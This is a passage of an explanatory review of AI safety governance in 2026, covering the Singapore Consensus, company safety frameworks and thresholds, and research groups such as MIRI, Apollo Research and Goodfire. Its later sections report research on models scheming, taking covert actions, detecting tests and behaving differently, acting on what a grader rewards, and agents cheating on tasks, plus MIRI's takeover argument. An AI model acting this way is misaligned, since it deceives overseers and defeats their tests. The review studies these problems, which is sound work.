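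Chinese institutions also produce international reviews. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Most of the authors are Chinese, but the others include the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and Malcolm Murray, who also led a chapter of Bengio's report.

### What rival experts agreed on in Singapore

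Singapore has good relations with both China and the United States, and has used them to bring the two countries' researchers together. Its government held meetings in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on what safety researchers should work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The Shanghai AI Laboratory sent several people, and Concordia AI helped to write the text. Everyone took part as an individual, so the result does not bind any company or government.

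The 2025 version had three parts: assessing risks, building reliable systems, and controlling them after release. In 2026 the group added a fourth, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, because the number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Its priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested
- ways for people to check the AI systems that companies now use to oversee other AI systems
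- studies of how much a model really helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, along with worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA
- tools that help defenders fix security flaws faster, and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks
- deliberately retraining models with downloadable weights to do harm, before their release, to find out how dangerous they could become

The last of these is the most surprising, because Chinese companies release most of the strongest downloadable models and would have to do much of the testing. An employee of Alibaba, which publishes such models, contributed, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai did. The American centre's recent reports on Chinese models were about Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

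According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers took proposals from Bengio's report and other sources, sent a draft to everyone attending, and revised it several times to keep the points with broad support. This method favours agreement, so the document mostly leaves out expert disagreements, which Bengio's report includes.

Agreeing also meant giving up fairly little. Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing safety research often puts a country or company at little or no competitive disadvantage. The document doesn't cover harder questions, such as whether to slow development down or who may buy advanced chips. Its contributors also admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, but more research would not provide those incentives.

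The agreement is still useful because a Chinese or American official who wants to fund joint work on testing can point to a list that experts from both countries have accepted. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. There is no evidence that the Singapore meetings led to this, but they covered some of the same technical subjects.

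### Who is missing

The American government is the most important absentee. It has nobody on Bengio's panel, and no American official is among the Singapore contributors, although American academics and companies are prominent in both. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the UN panel, so an agreement without it would leave out most of the industry.

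Some experts also work on several of these projects. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the Singapore steering committee and helped to draft the European code. The World Internet Conference report and the Singapore Consensus share at least five contributors. These experts are well qualified, and the overlap helps the groups learn from each other, but it also makes agreement among their documents weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

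Africa has three members on Bengio's panel (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), as does Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). Both regions are even less represented among the report's 34 writers, including Bengio. Only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI gives an affiliation outside Europe and North America.

The evidence is just as uneven. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Phillips gives an example from the UN panel's report in which a Tigrinya machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Tigrinya is spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Few of the people who design and review safety tests would notice that mistake, although a Tigrinya-speaking nurse would see it at once.

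## Preparedness teams inside AI companies

A company's own safety staff already have the access that METR and the government institutes must ask for. They can test a model during training and question the colleagues who built it. But they work for the executives who decide when the model goes on sale. A safety framework, a company's written policy tying levels of AI capability to required protections, is meant to limit those executives' freedom. A level at which the policy requires stronger protections is called a capability threshold.

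### From a danger to a release decision

The large companies' frameworks have roughly the same five steps:

1. The company names a danger. OpenAI, according to The Decoder, tracks only capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible.
2. It defines a threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, is a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
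3. Its staff test whether a model has reached the threshold, often with outside experts.
4. If the model has reached it, or if they can't rule that out, the company adds protections, such as filters, monitoring and better security against theft of the model.
5. Senior executives decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI went through the first four steps in August 2026 with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of tests OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused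 internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. It made all this public within a day of reaching its conclusion.

A model's safeguards can differ between customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same model, but Fable is generally available, while Mythos is mainly for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can also use Mythos without vetting through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws. Fable has filters that block most biology research and high-risk security work, and an older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about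 55% fewer requests than the version before it. Anthropic says the filters are as robust as before. If so, the change made Fable more convenient without making it less safe, but Anthropic has a reason to believe this because it profits from fewer blocks.

Testing is the hardest step. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's higher biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have changed it. Suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says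 makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### The three main frameworks

| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
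| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Internal councils of senior staff |
| What it may waive | Some requirements, if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections | The protections it recommends for the whole industry, if rivals don't adopt them | It presents its protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole |

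Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although cyberattacks were its reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing, because the old threshold had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

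The clauses that let a company waive its safeguards matter more than its lists of risks. OpenAI's clause allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) links this clause to pressure on companies to release models quickly. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but criticises the sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure the company must be that they work. Without such a standard, OpenAI can meet the requirement with weak evidence.

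Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or releasing models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended that commitment. The policy, now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

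Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither situation includes a close race against at least one careless rival, which is what Anthropic says it is preparing for. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in such a race, but it doesn't promise one.

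Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the new text mainly as a guide to what Anthropic intends. Withdrawing a promise openly before it comes due has some merit. But the argument about careless rivals works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and any developer can say that about itself.

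The new policy gives some people more power to object. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both approve any decision that Anthropic justifies largely by comparing its risks with those of other companies. At least 200 employees must see each risk report in full. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic may not use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

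Some of this is becoming law. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice has similar rules. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for these laws and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also has a separate legal document. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that this document contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. As a result, a regulator can enforce only the narrower legal document.

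### xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, is unusual in giving numbers. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about subjects such as biological weapons. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Outsiders can check such rules easily, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

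Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta has committed to stop developing any model that reaches the highest risk level and not to release any model at the level below. But it considers whether a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a dangerous ability may not count towards the risk level if people can already get it elsewhere.

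Much less is known about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of some of the most widely used downloadable models. It signed a set of Chinese industry safety commitments in December 2024 but had not published its own framework a year later. In September 2025, the American government's testing centre reported that when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test.

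### Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up research

Anthropic's rule on automated research may be the most important threshold now in use, because faster AI research would bring every other danger closer. The company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts it as met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated research. That requires three things:

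- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. The normal rate is both the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much and the rate it would expect without AI's help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to produce still more acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for 9-fold growth combined. At double the rate, combined growth would be 9² = 81-fold in a year. At METR's best estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the old rate, it would be 9^1.9, or about 65-fold.

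Anthropic has had trouble deciding what to measure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a new one, which Anthropic reworded in April and again in July. Since July, AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes has not counted as crossing the threshold. The changes are public and reasoned, but a company that keeps rewriting a limit as its models approach it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the limit is firm.

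*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and finds that the company's statements changed quickly in the autumn. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it stated in the technical report on Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a new version of the prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

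The last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. Mowshowitz still rejected the judgement on Mythos 5.2. METR had measured the acceleration with a somewhat newer internal model, but the two models were close in ability, and METR's figures gave Anthropic little reason for confidence. Zinner found no announcement of the new determination outside the prospectus, which does not specify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

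Ajeya Cotra of METR had already reached the same conclusion without relying on future models. After reading her colleagues' study of Anthropic alongside the company's policy, she wrote that it "looks like" the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted by Mowshowitz). The study's main findings support her on most points.

The weak point is the comparison with progress without AI. METR's guess about AI's share implies that progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old pace. Twice the old pace is only about 1.7 times as fast as that, which falls short of a doubling. METR's estimates are too rough to settle the question, and its staff disagree. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. Cotra was judging the position in the autumn, after several more months of progress.

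Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including misconduct by staff or the models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is much further off. One way to reach it is for new generations of models to arrive five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, so a doubling of the kind METR found at Anthropic would fall far short.

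### How the companies measure their own progress

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the source of the 46% figure for research tasks of two to four hours, also breaks the results down by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than $500,000 in a working year. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" and wants a full AI researcher by March 2028.

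The 46% estimate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. They probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to fail at, so the success rate across all research would be lower. This selection is less likely to explain the rise from 23% in March, unless researchers also became better at choosing suitable tasks.

Anthropic has reported that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. *When AI builds itself*, also from Anthropic, warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Such figures are useful for spotting a trend inside one company, but much less useful for deciding whether the company has crossed a threshold, since the same people choose the measure, collect the data and face the consequences of the result.

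### Safety cases and engineering practice

AI companies increasingly defend their decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear engineers began using safety cases formally in 1965. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a similar structure in its chapter on misaligned models, which rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

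Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. AI researchers mostly test a finished model to decide whether it is safe to release. Aircraft, they argue, are safe because of decisions that engineers make throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. They also found a published AI safety argument that doesn't explain why its evidence supports its claim. A safety case done badly turns into what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made.

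Their criticism is aimed mainly at published research, so it applies only partly to Anthropic's report. Some of the report's claims concern how the company trained its models and what happened when staff deliberately used training methods designed to go wrong. But the report concludes that harm from an unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A nuclear regulator would not accept that level of assurance about a reactor, though reactor failures are better understood than AI failures. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects instead that companies would do better to collect evidence than to build arguments for a conclusion.

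Outside review helps, but it has limits. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The company had just raised its rating of this misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the investor news service Webull. It thought its old arguments probably still held, but it was less sure after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

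### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

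Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while giving outside investigators information they need, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly when the disclosure embarrasses it. Outsiders would have to see the messages to judge. Either way, METR's work depends on employees speaking frankly to it, and those still at OpenAI now have a reason to be careful. Anthropic's promises to its own staff might not prevent a similar dispute, because they protect people who raise safety concerns, while the dispute at OpenAI is about confidential information.

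### Calls to slow down

Employees have also tried to influence their companies from outside. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing was safer than taking a complaint to an outside investigator because the letter went to the government and did not single out any employer.

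On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, now part of SpaceX, supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was partway through its study of Anthropic's own acceleration at the time.

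Anthropic also has large bills, which become harder to pay each month it holds back a better model. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027.

Even so, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

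The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is much smaller than the six-week delay partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which can improve the methods used in the eventual run, and because other companies aren't waiting. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that nobody can test yet, but even if it were ten times too low, the postponement would be less than a month. Anthropic could still use the six weeks to fix weaknesses in its security, which is the purpose Amodei gave for the delay.

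Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait for each new frontier model. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written by a leading company would protect it from competitors. That charge is weaker because the plan goes beyond paperwork and would let the government block risky training runs, including Anthropic's.

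On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures four days later but objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could keep it steady while making their models far more capable through reinforcement learning.

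### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known grades for the companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people), governance, and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for existential safety.

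The institute campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, so it is not neutral, although it published its criteria and did not do the grading itself. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, which favours firms that write long reports. Most of the evidence is now a year old.

Gray Swan, a security company, instead measures how models behave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, records how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did fairly well at 8.0%, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, 62.8%. Google has one safety framework, so a customer would learn little from a grade for that framework about which of the two models to trust.

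## Independent alignment research groups

Safety staff at an AI company mostly have to make the next model safe enough to release. Groups outside the companies can ask whether that way of building AI will ever be safe, and they give very different answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks it won't become safe in time and campaigns to stop it. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers. Goodfire studies the calculations inside a model, and LawZero is designing AI that would have no goals of its own.

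### MIRI: from mathematics to a campaign

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to an extract from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* in Greater Kashmir's *Looking into the Future*. MIRI has about 42 employees, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. For most of its history, its researchers tried to work out mathematically, before anyone built a very capable reasoner, how one would behave. They studied how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and what it should believe about mathematical statements it hasn't had time to check.

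Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it doesn't help with statements the reasoner hasn't checked. An ideal reasoner would know, for example, whether a very distant digit of π is a 7. In 2016 MIRI published an algorithm for reasoners that lack this knowledge. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where imaginary traders bet on statements, and it sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If the digits of π show no pattern, the algorithm learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% long before it could calculate the digit. The theory is impressive, but the algorithm is far too slow to use and has little in common with the way companies train language models.

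In 2024 MIRI gave up on finding a technical solution in time. MIRI (2024) announced that it had moved from alignment research to public communication and policy, and that it had about two years of reserves. According to a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, had come to think that people aren't yet intelligent enough to attempt alignment and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

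The two men set out their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares went through the argument in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026):

1. Developers don't write a model's goals. They train it on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and it picks up any tendency that helps, including cheating and gathering resources.
2. A system with such tendencies and much more ability than people would compete with them for the same resources. It wouldn't need to hate anyone, and people would lose.
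3. Today's models are safe because an attempt to destroy humanity would fail. Once an attempt could succeed, nobody would get a second chance to learn from the mistake.

Soares therefore wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI but allow specialised systems, such as those for cancer research. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so he proposes that the United States and China treat those chips like nuclear material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between the two would be enough to stop everyone else. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 50%.

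Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity, but this is more an assertion than an argument. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI since the 2000s, disputes the second step's assumption that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. He suspects that superintelligent systems tend to become compassionate, even if they start out nasty. But in a debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he admitted that he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't "quite managed to yet". Since Goertzel himself is unsure of his theory, it is a poor reason to take the risk.

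The third step looks easier to dispute. If AI improves gradually, weaker models will fail in smaller ways first, and developers can learn from that. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure, but people stopped it and studied it. Soares takes such incidents as support for his view. He compares the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which are useful but don't make the potion of immortality work. The incidents do support the first step, since the agents had evidently learned to cheat. But the third step depends on whether a remedy that works on today's models will fail on much stronger ones, and the incidents don't show that.

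MIRI's work in 2026 is nearly all persuasion. The institute started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch, gave away 1,000 copies of the book, and compiled a memo of Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. A treaty would need China's support, but general statements of goodwill commit a government to very little.

### Apollo Research: testing for deception

Apollo Research has focused since its founding on whether safety training really changes a model or only teaches it to look safe. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, co-founded it in May 2023. It has offices in London and San Francisco, and the San Francisco office had three people this May. Its main subject is scheming, which its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. At the time of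 the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Apollo demonstrated that a language model under pressure could deceive its user. A year later it showed that frontier models could scheme in controlled tests.

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to train the behaviour away. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and require the model to refuse and raise the problem openly if it can't comply.

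The researchers used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 simulated settings, to test whether the training carried over to new situations. The people who built these evaluations had not built the training tasks, and they used different methods. OpenAI ran a separate test on conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
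| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but deception in the realistic conversations fell by only about half. OpenAI warns that the two kinds of test use different methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why deception fell less.

One likely reason is that the training also made the models better at recognising tests. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions rose if they removed statements about being tested and fell if they added such statements. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they detect signs of a test. Reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming also made models more aware of tests, so the problem will probably grow.

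### Models that recognise a test

Models can tell tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors.

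A model that can spot a test when asked to won't necessarily behave differently when it suspects one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but this had little effect on their behaviour. That conflicts with what Apollo and OpenAI found. The effect may depend on the model and the behaviour.

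Merely suspecting that a model knows it is being tested can make the test useless. In early 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises Anthropic for treating this as a procedural footnote rather than an alarm. Anthropic has since become more open about the problem. In its August risk report, it accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

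Apollo Research has also changed its plans. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) puts research on how scheming arises ahead of tests of current models, because such tests can't show what the next generation will do. Its July 2026 paper with OpenAI is an example of the new approach. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically to one whose only goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

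*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then got a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Because the information came from training rather than the task's instructions, the models had less reason to suspect a test.

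The researchers used versions of o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. With a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. These were experimental versions without safety training, and the trend was weaker in some other tests. The result is still a problem for the 2025 method, because a model that acts mainly on what the grader rewards would easily pass anti-scheming training.

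Critics point out that many deception tests are staged. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that researchers often give a model a goal and then add a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. Such a test can show that a model is capable of deception, but not how often it deceives people in normal use. The objection is fair, and the best way to answer it is to study how models behave in normal use.

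Under an agreement announced in November 2026, six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them and whether any model has tried to do so during OpenAI's own use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may keep supporting evidence out of the published reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the work but said the access was nothing like the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

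Apollo's finances now also need scrutiny. The company became a public benefit corporation in January, which lets it weigh a public mission against profit, and took money from investors (Apollo Research, 2026). It sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents, and its preferred customers include leading developers of such agents. Some of the firms it evaluates could therefore become its customers. As a safeguard, one of its three board seats goes to an independent director who is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project holds that seat, but the other two directors can outvote him.

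### Goodfire: looking inside the model

Apollo's 2025 study relied on reading what the models wrote while they reasoned, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Interpretability researchers try to read the model's internal calculations instead. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded in 2024, is one of the best-funded groups doing this.

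A language model turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them step by step until it can predict what comes next. The units that produce these numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret one at a time. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) explains that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects, and that tens of thousands can be involved in one answer.

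A common technique is to look for patterns across many neurons. Researchers write each list of activations *x* as a sum of patterns, or features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength in this piece of text. A small extra network learns the features by making the following quantity as small as possible, where *x̂* is the sum on the right-hand side above:

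‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|)

The first part penalises an inaccurate copy of the activations, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strong and guess what it stands for. If a feature seems to represent doubt, they can turn it up and see whether the model's answers become more tentative. This test is important because a feature may appear alongside a behaviour without causing it. The method still misses part of the calculation because the copy is never exact.

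Work-Bench's *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* reports that Goodfire halved a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) by training the model using what it had learned about the model's internals. Goodfire also found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model trained on biological data. Work-Bench has invested in Goodfire, so it has a reason to choose flattering examples. Still, the Alzheimer's work shows why customers outside AI safety might pay for interpretability, since a model can pick up patterns that its developers never noticed.

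Goodfire's critics worry about using interpretability in training, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a detector finds no dishonesty inside it. The model may become honest, or it may become dishonest in a way the detector misses. In the second case, the model is no safer and the detector is no longer a reliable test. Apollo met the same difficulty with its rules against covert actions. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only as checks. Banning the technique would mean giving up improvements like the fall in hallucinations.

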